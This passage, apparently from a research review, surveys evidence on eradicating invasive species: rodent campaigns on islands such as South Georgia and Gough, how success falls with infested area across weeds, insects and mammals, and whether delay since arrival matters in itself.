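South Georgia covers about 3,900 km², but much of it is ice. Glaciers that rats don't cross divided the habitable land into separate blocks, so the team could clear one block without rats moving in from the next. The Government of South Georgia and the South Sandwich Islands describes three phases of baiting, in 2011, 2013 and 2015, using three helicopters. Crews baited the insides of the old whaling stations by hand. National Geographic's *Large Island Declared Rat-Free in Biggest Removal Success* (2018) reported that David Will,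 a mapping specialist, kept updating maps of where bait had fallen to ensure that it reached every possible rat territory. More than two years after the last drop, a team with three sniffer dogs searched for six months and found no rats or mice (Mongabay, *South Georgia declared rat free in largest ever rodent eradication program*, 2018).

Spatz and colleagues appear to have left the South Georgia campaign out of their totals, probably because they counted only operations that treated a whole island. The successful rat eradications they list add up to about 95,000 hectares, less than the area baited on South Georgia.

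South Georgia shows that a long-established population can still be removed. Rats fill an island within a few decades and gain no more land after that. The team could remove South Georgia's rats because sea and ice bounded the population and helicopters could reach all of it. Crews also removed rats in 2008 from Hawadax, in Alaska's Aleutian chain, which the rats had reached from a shipwreck in the late 18th century. On both islands, rats had killed seabirds for some 200 years before they were removed, so the delay still did harm.

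### Why mice survived on Gough

Mice are harder to poison than rats. Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands* that a rat tends to finish a piece of food, while a mouse nibbles, moves on and may come back later. Mice also need more brodifacoum relative to their body weight. Their home ranges are typically smaller, so a gap in the bait too small to matter for rats could contain a mouse's whole territory.

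By 2021 these difficulties looked manageable. In New Zealand, 29 of 36 attempts to eradicate mice had succeeded, as had nearly all attempts worldwide since 2007. Broome, Brown and colleagues (2019) concluded that eradicating mice was less difficult than people had thought if managers planned carefully and followed best practice. Crews had cleared mice from Antipodes Island (2,100 hectares) and from more than 3,000 hectares of South Georgia. In *South Georgia (Islas Georgias del Sur) declared free of introduced rodents*, Cooper (2018) wrote that the result gave hope for Gough.

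Gough is a 6,500-hectare island in the South Atlantic, where unusually large mice kill seabird chicks and sometimes adults. Britain's Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) and its partners spent more than a decade preparing to remove the mice, and the planners worried mainly about rain. In an earlier trial, mice had eaten the bait readily and other animals had taken a negligible amount.

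In the winter of 2021, helicopters baited the whole island twice, with the drops around the base four weeks apart. *A lesson for planning rodent eradications* (Samaniego 2022) reports that searchers found no bait in 157 square metres of the lowlands there 23 days after the first drop. Five days after the second drop, about 2 of the nearly 12 kg per hectare remained. Bait lasted about six times longer in the rainier highlands, so rain was not the main cause of the loss in the lowlands.

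Slugs, another introduced species, seemed to be the main cause of the bait loss. A slug in the laboratory ate only about 0.02 g of bait a day, but thirteen slugs per square metre would be enough to account for the 0.26 g per square metre that the lowlands were losing daily. The team had brought 23% extra bait and used it for a third drop over much of the lowlands, where about 81% of it disappeared in four nights. By then, cameras in the area had detected no mice for weeks. Another camera later filmed one, as BBC News reported in *Heartbreak over 'failed' bid to remove Gough Island's mice*.

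RSPB's *Island Restoration News* (2024) summarises an independent review of the failure. The reviewers thought it highly probable that the team had applied too little bait for such a dense population of large mice, and that birds and invertebrates had eaten too much of it. They thought it somewhat less likely that bad weather and empty buckets had left gaps in the bait coverage, or that survivors of the first drop had ignored later bait because each had more natural food. New Zealand's eradication advisers doubted that gaps alone could explain the failure.

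The reviewers' point about natural food applies to repeated drops. Killing most of the mice leaves more food for the rest, so the survivors may be less likely to eat bait from the second drop than from the first. The chance of missing a mouse twice would then be higher than the figure obtained by multiplying the chances of missing it in each drop, which assumes the drops are independent.

The attempt may have come very close to eradicating the mice. Genetic tests suggest that the mice now in the southern half of the island descend from extremely few survivors. If so, a modest improvement in the method might be enough next time. But nobody has sampled mice from the northern half, where others may have survived. Also, two of the 20 mice tested for poison had surprisingly high levels of it. Those two may have been about to die, or they may have tolerated a dose that kills other mice. If tolerance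 helped the survivors, the next attempt could need stronger bait.

The baiting helped the birds for a while. Tristan albatrosses had bred successfully in an average of 30% of attempts over the previous 20 years. Two years after the operation, the rate was still about 75% across nine monitored sites. This was an excellent result for control, but the mice are still there and their numbers are recovering.

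In 2023 another attempt against mice failed, on Midway Atoll in the Hawaiian chain. Springer and colleagues describe a workshop where specialists compared the two failures. Both teams had broadly followed best practice, and nobody could identify a single cause. Slugs had eaten bait on Gough, as had cockroaches and woodlice-like isopods on Midway. Mice on both islands had also learnt to eat seabirds, so some may have preferred meat to cereal pellets. This is plausible, but two islands are too few to test it. The specialists also considered whether two failures after a long run of successes might be coincidence. They had little evidence because many teams had not monitored bait and conditions closely enough to diagnose a failure.

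### Why the tropics are harder

Rodent eradications succeed less often on tropical islands than on temperate ones. Many tropical islands have no lean season, so rats can find natural food and breed all year. Some young are therefore likely to be in the nest, not yet eating bait, whenever helicopters drop it. Land crabs also eat large amounts of bait and are unharmed by it.

Crabs don't explain every failure. Pacific rats survived a 2011 eradication attempt on Henderson Island, in the South Pacific, but investigators did not think crabs had caused problems there, according to the RSPB. Crews have cleared rats from many other tropical islands with crabs. Before deciding on another attempt, the RSPB planned to count Henderson's crabs again and test which bait the rats preferred.

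Weiss, Brescia and colleagues (2025), in *Invasive rodent eradications in French Pacific islands*, reviewed 85 attempts on 77 islands between 1982 and 2022. Success rates differed widely within the tropics, with 90% of attempts succeeding in New Caledonia and Wallis but only 56% in French Polynesia. Nearly all the attempts in both regions used brodifacoum, so the choice of poison can't explain the gap. Island size might explain it, because the islands in New Caledonia and Wallis were all smaller than about 60 hectares, while some in French Polynesia were larger.

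These percentages are not directly comparable with the worldwide 88%. Weiss and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if monitoring at least two years later found no rodents, so an island that rats had reinvaded by then would count as a failure. Spatz and colleagues would leave that island out. The 72% of rat eradications worldwide that lasted is a fairer comparison. Weiss and colleagues also found that 76% of operations in New Caledonia had no measures to prevent reinvasion, so rodents may return to some of the islands counted as successes.

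A failed attempt does not rule out a later success. In 2012 a crew on Wake Atoll, a US territory in the Pacific, removed one of its two rat species but not the other. To help plan a second attempt there, Samaniego, Kappes and colleagues studied islands where a repeat attempt had worked (*Lessons learned from failed island rodent eradications redone successfully*, 2020). No result from a second attempt on Wake appears to have been published by December 2026.

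### Campaigns under way and planned

Several current projects are more complex than most of those counted in the 88% figure. Seychelles Nation's *Invasive species eradication programme gets underway on Alphonse* (October 2026) reported that crews were removing rats, mice, cats and chickens from one tropical atoll. Springer and colleagues list plans to remove mice from Marion Island, mice, cats and pigs from Auckland Island, and mice, rats and cats from Amsterdam Island. The RSPB intends to try again on Gough.

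The US government is considering an even larger programme in the Aleutians. In early December 2026 it published a draft plan to remove rats from four uninhabited islands, Attu, Kiska, Amchitka and Great Sitkin, the Daily Sitka Sentinel reported in *Feds release plan to rid four islands in Alaska's Aleutian chain* (2026). Attu alone covers nearly 900 km², about 30 times the area of Hawadax. The preferred option relies mainly on brodifacoum pellets, according to ECOticias' *After removing rats from Hawadax Island in 2008* (2026).

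Crews would treat one island at a time, with years in between. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Rat Eradication on Four Aleutian Islands EIS* gives winter 2027 as the date for a final decision. Ships probably brought the rats during or after the Second World War, so they have been there for much less time than the rats on Hawadax had. The war also left tunnels and collapsing buildings, and the agency's *Rat Eradication on Four Uninhabited Aleutian Islands EIS Questions & Answers* lists these among the places where rats may live. Bait dropped from a helicopter won't reach inside a tunnel, so crews may have to bait those places by hand, as others did in South Georgia's whaling stations.

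## How success falls as the infested area grows

Several reviews of campaigns against weeds, insects and plant diseases have found that eradication becomes less likely as the infested area grows, but they differ on how quickly the chance of success falls. Planners know from the start how much ground they have to clear on an island, but on a mainland the area depends on how far the invader has spread, which managers often learn only after the campaign has begun.

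### California's weeds and the 1,000-hectare rule

A common rule of thumb is that managers shouldn't expect to eradicate a weed from more than 1,000 hectares. It comes from Rejmánek and Pitcairn's chapter in *Turning the Tide*, edited by Veitch and Clout (2002). They used records from the California Department of Food and Agriculture, which tried to eradicate 53 infestations of 18 weed species between 1972 and 2000. Staff mapped each infestation, treated it, and returned repeatedly to kill regrowth and seedlings. They counted a weed as eradicated once they found no plants for three years in a row.

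| Gross area at the start | Eradicated | Unfinished | Share eradicated | Mean work hours, eradicated | Mean work hours, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 ha | 13 | 2 | 87% | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1–1 ha | 3 | 4 | 43% | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1–100 ha | 5 | 9 | 36% | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101–1,000 ha | 3 | 10 | 23% | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 ha | 0 | 4 | 0% | – | 42,751 |

Rejmánek and Pitcairn concluded that professionals can usually eradicate a weed infestation smaller than one hectare but, with realistic resources, are very unlikely to eradicate one larger than 1,000 hectares. The first conclusion depends mostly on infestations smaller than 0.1 hectares. Of the seven infestations between 0.1 and 1 hectare, staff had eradicated only three.

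The 1,000-hectare limit is based on just four infestations. Even if each had the same 23% chance of eradication as those in the next smaller size class, the chance that none would be eradicated is about one in three. The table shows a fairly steady decline in success, with no sudden drop at 1,000 hectares. A later analysis by Pluess and others, covering 173 campaigns, put the dividing line at 4,905 hectares.

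Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought managers should still try to eradicate the most harmful weeds from areas above the limit, or at least reduce and contain them. The limit was mainly a warning about cost. At their estimate of $96 per work hour, a successful eradication cost an average of about $6,000 in the smallest size class and $177,000 in the 101–1,000 hectare class. The four largest projects had already cost about $4 million each and were not finished.

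### Gross and net area

The rule refers to gross area, which is all the ground over which a weed is scattered. Staff must search all of it on every visit but treat only part of it, called the net area. In the three successful campaigns with gross areas above 100 hectares, the net areas were only 0.20, 0.49 and 0.92 hectares.

Staff spent an average of 1,845 hours on each of those three, roughly a year's work for one person, to treat less than a hectare. They spent some of that time travelling and must have spent much of the rest searching. The three successes therefore show that managers can clear a very sparse weed from hundreds of hectares, but not that they can clear a dense one, which nobody in the California records did over an area that large.

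A manager who compares a net area with the 1,000-hectare limit will be far too optimistic. The Scotch thistle infestation with a net area of 0.20 hectares was spread over more than 100 hectares, so its gross area was more than 500 times its net area.

Searching takes so long partly because seeds survive in the soil. If a weed is scattered over 500 hectares and its seeds live for ten years, one search a year adds up to 5,000 hectares of searching, even if the plants cover a single hectare. Panetta (2011), in *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes*, offers a way to predict how long a programme will take using only the infested area, the longest time the seeds can survive, and yearly records of whether staff found the weed at each site. According to *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand*, the predictor of success that researchers cite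 most often is the ability to stop more of the weed arriving, followed by the extent of the infestation and the lifespan of its seeds.

### Insects and plant diseases

California's records can't show whether area matters more than other likely causes of success. Pluess and colleagues tested four likely causes at once in 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant pathogens (microbes that cause plant disease). The four were the extent of the infestation, the reaction time, how much managers knew about the species beforehand, and whether the campaign took place on an island. Just under half of the campaigns succeeded, and only the extent of the infestation predicted success.

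Few campaign reports gave the infested area, so Pluess and colleagues sorted infestations into four levels. A local infestation had a single small focus, such as a field or a nursery. A regional one had up to ten foci, and a national one usually had more. An international campaign involved several countries, or several states or provinces in North America. Their estimate implies that each step up this scale cuts the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by about 40%, although the true figure could be from roughly 10% to 60%. Still, 32% of the national campaigns succeeded.

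Some of the apparent effect of area may come from isolation. Twenty-one campaigns took place entirely in protected places such as glasshouses, where walls limit an insect's spread. Reaction time showed no effect, but this is weak evidence that speed doesn't matter, because about three-quarters of the campaigns began within a year, leaving few slow ones to compare.

Tobin, Kean and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs*, covered more programmes and measured infested areas in square kilometres. They built the Global Eradication and Response Database (GERDA), which they used to study 672 programmes against insects and other arthropods in 91 countries. Of these, 395 succeeded, 110 failed, and 167 were still in progress or had an unknown result. The success rate among programmes with a known result was 78%. Including the other 167 would put it between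 59%, if they all failed, and 84%, if they all succeeded.

The odds of success fell gently as area grew, by a factor of 1.3 for each tenfold increase (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.5). At that rate, a programme with a 90% chance of success at one hectare (odds of nine to one) would have an 84% chance at 100 hectares and a 76% chance at 10,000 hectares. In California the odds roughly halved with each tenfold increase, if unfinished projects count as failures.

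Detectability had a much larger effect than area. Tobin and colleagues generally rated an insect as highly detectable if managers had a sensitive way to monitor it, such as a trap baited with its sex pheromone. The odds of success were 8.1 times higher for these species than for those that were hard to detect. Taken literally, this estimate means that high detectability would offset a hundred-millionfold difference in area. Both estimates are uncertain, but even with the effect of detectability at the low end of its range and the effect of area at the high end, high detectability would still offset more than a thousandfold difference.

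Area and detectability still predicted success when Tobin and colleagues excluded the spongy moth and the Mediterranean fruit fly from the analysis. These two species made up 19% of the programmes, and many countries keep permanent trapping networks for them, so they might have produced these results on their own.

The effects of area and detectability are also hard to separate, because an insect that can't be trapped has usually spread further by the time someone notices it. The odds of eradicating insects that bore into wood or feed under bark, which are hard to see and treat, were 14.6 times lower than for insects that eat leaves or fruit.

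### Ants and other social insects

Almost all successful ant eradications have been in small areas. *Improving invasive ant eradication as a conservation tool* (Hoffmann, Luque and colleagues, 2016) found 316 campaigns, of which 144 succeeded, 74 failed and nearly all the rest were still in progress. The successes covered about 9,500 hectares in total, but 8,300 of those came from a single campaign, which removed red imported fire ants from the port of Brisbane in Australia. The other successes averaged less than ten hectares each. Ants from a larger population about 20 km away have since reinvaded part of the Brisbane area.

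Hoffmann and colleagues found no significant effect of area on success. This is only weak evidence that area doesn't matter, because most of the areas were too small to reveal much of a trend. They also excluded campaigns that sprayed organochlorine insecticides, which are now widely banned. Those campaigns included the biggest failures, such as the American fire ant programme, which covered more than 56 million hectares over 16 years. Including them would make area look more important, but it would also compare modern baits with an abandoned method.

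Ants may also be hard to eradicate because they are social. Most poison reaches the workers first, and a colony can lose many of them while its queen keeps breeding. Howse, Haywood and Lester (2023), in *Sociality reduces the probability of eradication success of arthropod pests*, compared 239 attempts, 50 of them against ants, wasps, bees and termites. They found that the odds of success were 79% lower for social species, after allowing for the campaign's date and length, whether it took place on an island, and the species' range of foods.

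Data on area were missing for about half of the attempts, so Howse and colleagues had to leave it out. If social insects had typically spread further before anyone tried to eradicate them, area would account for some of the 79%. Infestations on islands tend to be smaller, so leaving out area may also explain why they found nearly three times better odds on islands, while Pluess and colleagues, who did allow for extent, found no advantage. That isn't certain, however, because the two studies covered different pests.

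Howse and colleagues also collected the reasons people gave for 66 failures. The most common, in 56% of cases, was that the treatment did not work well enough. About a quarter of the teams could not find the pest reliably or determine how far it had spread, and 15% said it had spread faster than they expected. Both problems get worse as the infested area grows.

### What a larger area costs

Robertson and colleagues combined the costs of 11 large mammal removals in northern Europe with published costs from islands. They estimated that doubling the area reduced the cost per hectare by about 10%. The total cost therefore rises to 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times what it was. Since 2 to the power 0.85 is about 1.8, total cost grows roughly as area to the power 0.85:

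total cost ∝ area^0.85

Under this relation, clearing ten times the area costs about seven times as much. If clearing 1,000 hectares costs $1 million, clearing 10,000 costs about $7 million and clearing 100,000 costs about $50 million. The cost per hectare falls from $1,000 to about $700 and then about $500.

The 10% figure is rough. Many old campaigns recorded only the trappers' time, which Robertson and colleagues converted into money at an assumed $100,000 a year. Among the 11 large removals, trapper-years grew only about as fast as the square root of the area, which implies a bigger saving. Adding the number of animals removed to the area did not significantly improve the estimate of the work required. This helps with planning, because managers can map an infested area more easily than they can count the animals in it.

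Insect programmes show an even bigger saving. Using costs from 141 programmes, Tobin and colleagues found that total cost rose as area to the power 0.42. In 2005 dollars, their formula gives about $560,000 for one square kilometre and $3.8 million for 100. This may exaggerate the saving because they used the larger of the treated and quarantined areas, and a quarantine zone can cover a lot of land that nobody sprays.

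Successful insect programmes did not cost significantly more than failed ones of the same size. But managers have to pay the total cost, so a lower cost per hectare doesn't help if the budget stays fixed while the infestation grows.

### Large successes and near successes

The muskrat and coypu campaigns in Britain and Ireland are the strongest evidence against a fixed limit. The Scottish muskrat campaign covered 281,500 hectares and the coypu campaign more than 1.9 million. The table gives the figures Robertson and colleagues collected, along with those for Britain's failed campaign against American mink.

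| Campaign | Area (km²) | Trapper-years | Trapper-years per 100 km² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muskrat, Sussex | 81 | 18 | 22 | Eradicated |
| Muskrat, Surrey | 96 | 8 | 8.3 | Eradicated |
| Muskrat, Ireland | 414 | 21 | 5.1 | Eradicated |
| Muskrat, Shropshire | 1,813 | 61 | 3.4 | Eradicated |
| Muskrat, Scotland | 2,815 | 35.5 | 1.3 | Eradicated |
| Coypu, East Anglia | 19,210 | 192 | 1.0 | Eradicated |
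| American mink, Great Britain | 184,000 | 77 | 0.04 | Failed |

These areas overstate the ground that trappers had to cover. Robertson and colleagues drew a boundary around the outermost sightings and captures, so the coypu's 19,210 km² includes a lot of dry farmland between the wetlands where coypus lived. Mammals also leave no seeds, and they may walk into a trap, whereas somebody has to find each weed. An area limit for weeds therefore needn't apply to mammals.

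The mink campaign had far too few trappers for its area. It had 77 trapper-years, but scaling up from the coypu campaign suggests that it needed about 600 if the effort needed grows as the square root of area, or 1,300 if it grows as area to the power 0.85. More trappers might still not have been enough, because mink were spreading quickly from many places and could still escape from fur farms.

Among plants, kochia is the best candidate for an exception. Western Australia set out to remove it from 3,277 hectares, and after eight years and 15,536 work hours, workers had cleared it from 98% of the properties where it was known to grow, according to Rejmánek and Pitcairn. Eradication was not complete, but the work had taken less than five hours per hectare, compared with 16 on California's unfinished projects of more than 1,000 hectares. Rejmánek and Pitcairn had suggested that eradicating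 such large infestations would take even more hours per hectare than California had spent. Western Australia came close with far fewer, so the species and the site can matter more than the size of the infestation.

Witchweed, a parasitic plant that attacks crops, shows how long it can take to finish an eradication. It was once spread over 20,000 km² of North and South Carolina. A programme costing more than $250 million reduced it to 2,800 hectares of very light infestation over 45 years. The area had shrunk by more than 99%, but it was still nearly three times the 1,000-hectare limit.

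Beric (2014), in *Determinants of rapid response success for alien invasive species in aquatic ecosystems*, analysed 127 attempts to remove or reduce invaders in fresh water and the sea, with results that seem at first to contradict the decline with area. Habitat size did not affect whether managers eradicated the species, although they reduced its numbers more successfully in small habitats.

The size of a habitat is different from the infested area. A patch of seaweed the size of a tennis court may grow in a pond or a large bay, and divers might remove it equally well from either. In a lake, managers can also poison all the water at once, much as helicopters can bait a whole island. Beric found that chemicals eradicated species slightly more often than mechanical methods did. The result is therefore compatible with success falling as the infested area grows.

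### How the choice of campaigns distorts the rates

These studies include only infestations that somebody tried to eradicate. Managers do nothing about most invaders, and they probably attack a large infestation only when it looks unusually promising. California, for example, takes action against weeds it rates "A", and usually gives a "C" to weeds that are too widespread to eradicate. All 53 infestations in the table were of "A" rated weeds, so the large ones were those that officials still thought worth attacking. The success rate would probably be lower in a random sample of large infestations, so success may fall more steeply with area than these studies show.

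Unreported failures could have the opposite effect. Suppose managers attempt 100 small eradications, of which 80 succeed, and 100 large ones, of which 60 succeed. If half of the small failures go unreported but all of the large ones are reported, the small campaigns will appear to have an 89% success rate, and the gap between small and large will appear to be 29 percentage points instead of 20.

Nobody knows whether the failures missing from the record are mostly small ones. Tobin and colleagues thought people were reluctant to publicise failures, while the ecologist Daniel Simberloff, whom Pluess and colleagues cite, argued that failures get more publicity than successes. Large failures can be overlooked too, as Britain's mink campaign nearly was. A review of published work alone would have missed more than half of the ant campaigns that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

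Failure can also make an infestation larger. Tobin and colleagues measured each programme by the greatest extent it reached. If a pest escapes and the authorities widen the quarantine, the database will contain a large failed programme that may have started small. California's staff measured infestations at the start, which avoids this problem.

How a study counts unfinished campaigns may matter most. Pluess and colleagues counted every campaign still under way in December 2009 as a failure, which would lower the success rate for large infestations if they simply take longer to eradicate. For example, managers might start one small and one large campaign every year for 20 years, with small ones taking three years and large ones 15. Even if every campaign eventually succeeded, counting the unfinished ones as failures at the end of the 20 years would give a success rate of 85% for small infestations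 and 25% for large ones.

California's figures have the same weakness, because the campaigns against all 29 remaining infestations were unfinished rather than abandoned. Tobin and colleagues left out unfinished programmes and still found that success fell with area. Slow campaigns therefore can't account for all of the decline, though they may help explain why it looks so much steeper in California.

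## Whether time since arrival matters in itself

Older infestations tend to be larger, because most invaders keep spreading until someone stops them. It is harder to establish whether an old infestation is more difficult to eradicate than a young one of the same size. If it is, managers who find a small patch that has gone unnoticed for 20 years have reason to doubt that they can clear it, whereas if only size matters, they should treat it like any other patch that small.

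### Four kinds of delay

An invader usually arrives some time before anyone detects it. Managers then take time to decide on eradication and to begin treatment, and finishing often takes years.

The delay before detection can be much longer than the two that follow it. Most of the 33 years between the coypu's arrival in Britain and the first campaign passed before people began to worry about it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014* (2014) gives authorities two months after detecting a listed species to decide against eradicating it. Otherwise, they should apply eradication measures within three months of detection, according to the European Union's *Summary statistics on rapid eradication and management measures*. These deadlines can't shorten the time before detection. If an invader has spread unseen for ten years, starting eradication three months after detection instead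 of a year cuts the total delay from 11 years to ten and a quarter.

The final stage of an eradication can take longer than all the earlier work. Panetta notes that weed programmes often have to continue for decades. Of the 111 programmes covered in *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand*, managers had stopped 21 and were continuing 90. They had cleared every known infestation in only four programmes, each with a total infested area below one hectare. According to *Invasive species eradication*, managers usually wait about two years after the last find for animals, and three to five years for weeds, before declaring success.

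Tobin and colleagues found that the length of an insect eradication programme did not predict its outcome, and Beric found the same for freshwater and marine invaders. Neither study tested how soon the work began, and a long programme did not necessarily start late.

### The four-year and 11-month results

One study did find that starting sooner was associated with success. For *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012) expanded the dataset in which they had earlier found no effect of reaction time. The expanded dataset covered 173 campaigns against 94 species of invertebrates, plants and plant pathogens, and 88 of the campaigns (50.9%) succeeded.

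They used classification trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The software tries many questions, such as whether the infested area was below a certain size, and keeps the one that best separates successes from failures. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups. It compares questions by scoring how mixed the resulting groups are. A group in which a share p of the campaigns succeeded scores 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even mix and zero if all outcomes are the same. Splitting an even mix into two equal groups with success rates of 80% and 20% lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.32.

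Pluess and colleagues first grew a decision tree with all 29 factors available. It split the campaigns by habitat, region, extent, infested area and how the species had arrived, but not by reaction time. They then grew a second tree, in which the first two levels of splits were limited to factors that managers can influence. The first split was at 4,905 hectares, with a success rate of 66.7% below that area and 32.5% above it. Among the larger infestations, 46.6% of campaigns that began within 11 months succeeded, compared with 15.2% of later ones. These percentages give each species equal weight, however many campaigns it had.

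In the second tree, the best predictor of success below 4,905 hectares was whether managers had banned the movement of plants or equipment that might carry the pest. Close to 90% of campaigns with such a ban succeeded. The tree did not split campaigns below this size by reaction time.

The four-year threshold comes from another method, boosted trees, which combines hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. Pluess and colleagues used the fitted model to plot the chance of success against reaction time, averaging out the other factors. Success was likely for campaigns that began within about four years and unlikely for later ones. Beyond 50 years, the chance of success no longer changed with reaction time.

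There are several reasons not to treat four years or 11 months as a deadline. One is that reaction time was again measured from arrival in some cases and from detection in others. Suppose a weed arrives in 1980, a botanist finds it in 1990 and treatment begins in 1992. The reaction time is 12 years if the arrival date is known and two years if it isn't, so the same campaign could fall on either side of the four-year threshold.

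The data on area were also poor. Reports on 73 of the 173 campaigns gave no infested area, so the software sorted those campaigns by other factors that tended to divide the data similarly. Where an infestation had grown, Pluess and colleagues used its largest size. An infestation that grew from 2,000 to 20,000 hectares before officials acted would therefore count as a large one with a slow start. The group above 4,905 hectares had no upper limit. If the slow campaigns in it faced bigger infestations than the fast ones, area could explain some of the gap between 46.6% and 15.2%.

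Pluess and colleagues again counted unfinished campaigns as failures. They tested the second tree on campaigns they had not used to build it, and it correctly classified about two-thirds of the successes and about two-thirds of the failures. That is better than chance, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single threshold.

### How allowing for area can hide the effect of delay

Delay may matter mainly because it gives an invader time to spread over a larger area. *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* argues that the sooner people discover this wood-boring insect, the less time it has had to reproduce and spread. If delay matters only in this way, time since arrival should have no effect in a regression that already includes area.

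For example, suppose managers eradicate 80% of small infestations and 40% of large ones, whatever their age. Of 100 campaigns that start quickly, 90 face small infestations and ten face large ones, so 76 succeed. Of 100 that start slowly, 30 face small infestations and 70 face large ones, so 52 succeed. A regression that includes area would correctly show no effect of age, because fast and slow campaigns do equally well against infestations of the same size. Waiting would still lower the success rate, because more campaigns would face large infestations.

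This can't fully explain why the earlier study found no effect of time. If delay led to failure by increasing the infested area, reaction time should have predicted failure in a model that left out area. Pluess and colleagues fitted a model with reaction time as its only factor, and it scored slightly worse than one with no factors (188.4 against 187.0 on a scale that penalises extra factors, where lower is better).

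The most likely explanation is that the study included too few slow campaigns for an effect to show. Reaction time was also only weakly correlated with the extent of the infestation, and the estimate of its effect on success was imprecise. A campaign with a reaction time one standard deviation longer (a typical amount of variation in the data) could have had odds of success anywhere from 43% lower to 26% higher.

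### How quickly an infested area grows

A weak correlation between time and area is what one would expect from a mixture of species that spread at different speeds. In the simplest case, an invader spreads outwards from one point at a constant speed v. After t years it covers a circle of radius vt, so:

area = πv²t²

If v is in kilometres a year, the area is in square kilometres (1 km² is 100 hectares). An infestation that spreads at 0.1 km a year covers 3 hectares after one year and 1,000 hectares after about 18. At 1 km a year, it reaches 1,000 hectares in under two years. The insects in Tobin and colleagues' database spread at rates from less than 0.1 km to more than 100 km a year.

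| Speed of spread | Area after one year | Time to reach 1,000 ha | Time to reach 4,905 ha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 km a year | 3 ha | 18 years | 40 years |
| 1 km a year | 314 ha | 21 months | 4 years |
| 10 km a year | 31,400 ha | 9 weeks | 5 months |
| 100 km a year | 3.1 million ha | 1 week | 2 weeks |

An invader that spreads at 1 km a year takes about four years to reach 4,905 hectares, so the two thresholds that Pluess and colleagues found agree at that speed. This is probably a coincidence, because their data combined viruses, beetles and shrubs. An invader spreading a tenth as fast would take about 40 years to reach the same area.

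The circular model may also help explain why reaction time stopped mattering after 50 years. In that model, the area grows 121-fold between years 1 and 11, but only 44% between years 50 and 60. At the rate Tobin and colleagues found for insects, the earlier ten-year delay would cut the odds of success by about 42% and the later one by about 4%. Some old invaders, like the rats on South Georgia, have stopped spreading.

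Few real invasions spread as steadily as the circular model assumes. The edge of an invasion takes time to settle at a constant speed (*Transient Propagation of the Invasion Front in the Homogeneous Landscape*). The model is therefore least reliable in the early years, when eradication is most likely to work.

If the infested area grows exponentially, later delays enlarge it much more. Suppose it covers 3 hectares after one year and doubles every year after that. It reaches 1,000 hectares after a little over nine years, instead of the 18 years in the circular example. Each further year of waiting doubles the area, whereas waiting from year 17 to year 18 in the circular example adds only 12%.

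Long-distance jumps can make the area of a slow-spreading invasion grow almost exponentially. Suppose an invader spreads at only 0.1 km a year, but people carry it on tyres or in soil so that each patch starts one new patch every year. If the patches don't overlap, their total area passes 1,000 hectares within seven years. After ten years it is about 9,600 hectares, compared with 314 for a single patch without jumps, and managers have to find more than 500 separate patches.

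A long lag has the opposite effect. An ornamental shrub might stay in one garden for 30 years before it spreads, perhaps because it matures slowly or lacks a pollinator. Its residence time would then be long but its infested area tiny. Even a count from first detection can include a lag. *Assessing drivers of localized invasive spread to inform large‐scale management* treats the spongy moth's advance as a series of waiting times, each running from the first detection in a 5 km square until the population there is large enough to be unlikely to die out. Managers have a much easier task during that wait than after it, even though the moth may occupy the same square in both cases.

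### Effects of age at the same area

An infestation can also become harder to eradicate as it ages, even if its area stays the same. Suppose a plant first sets seed at three years old and its seeds survive for ten years in the soil. Workers who pull up every plant in the second year are finished, but if they come in the fourth year, they may have to return for another ten years, even if the patch has hardly grown. EPPO's *Elimination of plants at the site scale*, a summary from the European and Mediterranean plant protection organisation, lists time to maturity and seed longevity, along with the size of the infestation, among the factors that affect whether workers can clear a site. Workers therefore have a limited time to remove a plant like this before it seeds, and that time depends on when the species matures.

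Time since arrival need not always favour the invader. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (June 2026) analysed many earlier experiments on how strongly native plants hold back introduced species, which had been present for between six and 523 years. Resistance weakened at first, then strengthened again after about 200 years. The statistical evidence for this curve was marginal, and the experiments did not involve eradication. If the pattern is real, though, the passage of time could make a plant either harder or easier to remove, depending on how long it has already been present.

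Newer studies of eradication have not settled whether age matters at a given size. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes*, published in February 2026, found that workers were less likely to eradicate invasive plants from a site if the infestation was large or dense, or the ground was steep. Sites that had gone longer without treatment were slightly more likely to be clear, mainly because managers had stopped treating sites where they had already succeeded. This finding concerns time since the last treatment, so it provides little evidence about the disadvantage of starting late.

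The European Environment Agency's *EU makes progress against invasive alien species but spread continues* presents the EU's rapid eradications as evidence that acting fast makes a difference. In the latest reporting period, 23 countries carried out more than 300 rapid eradications, and about 60% were effective to some degree. But that figure includes no slow campaigns for comparison, and the rapid ones may also have faced smaller infestations or species that were easier to eradicate.

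### Working out a window for one infestation

The evidence supports starting early against a population that is still spreading, because the infested area grows during a delay and eradication succeeds less often over larger areas. The evidence that speed helps even when an infestation is already large is weaker, because the 11-month result may partly reflect differences in area. The evidence does not support a four-year deadline for all species, or giving up on a small infestation because it is old.

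Managers can instead estimate a window from the species' speed of spread and the largest area they could afford to clear. If the infestation is roughly circular and covers A square kilometres now, and the largest area they could clear is M, the time left is:

(√(M/π) − √(A/π)) / v

Suppose a weed covers 30 hectares and the budget is enough to eradicate it from up to 100. The weed's edge can advance about 255 metres before the infestation exceeds that limit. At 0.1 km a year, managers have about two and a half years to start, but at 1 km a year they have only three months. They don't need to know when the weed arrived, but they do need to know its full extent, because an undiscovered patch elsewhere could mean that the infestation is already over the limit.

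## How early detection and rapid response work

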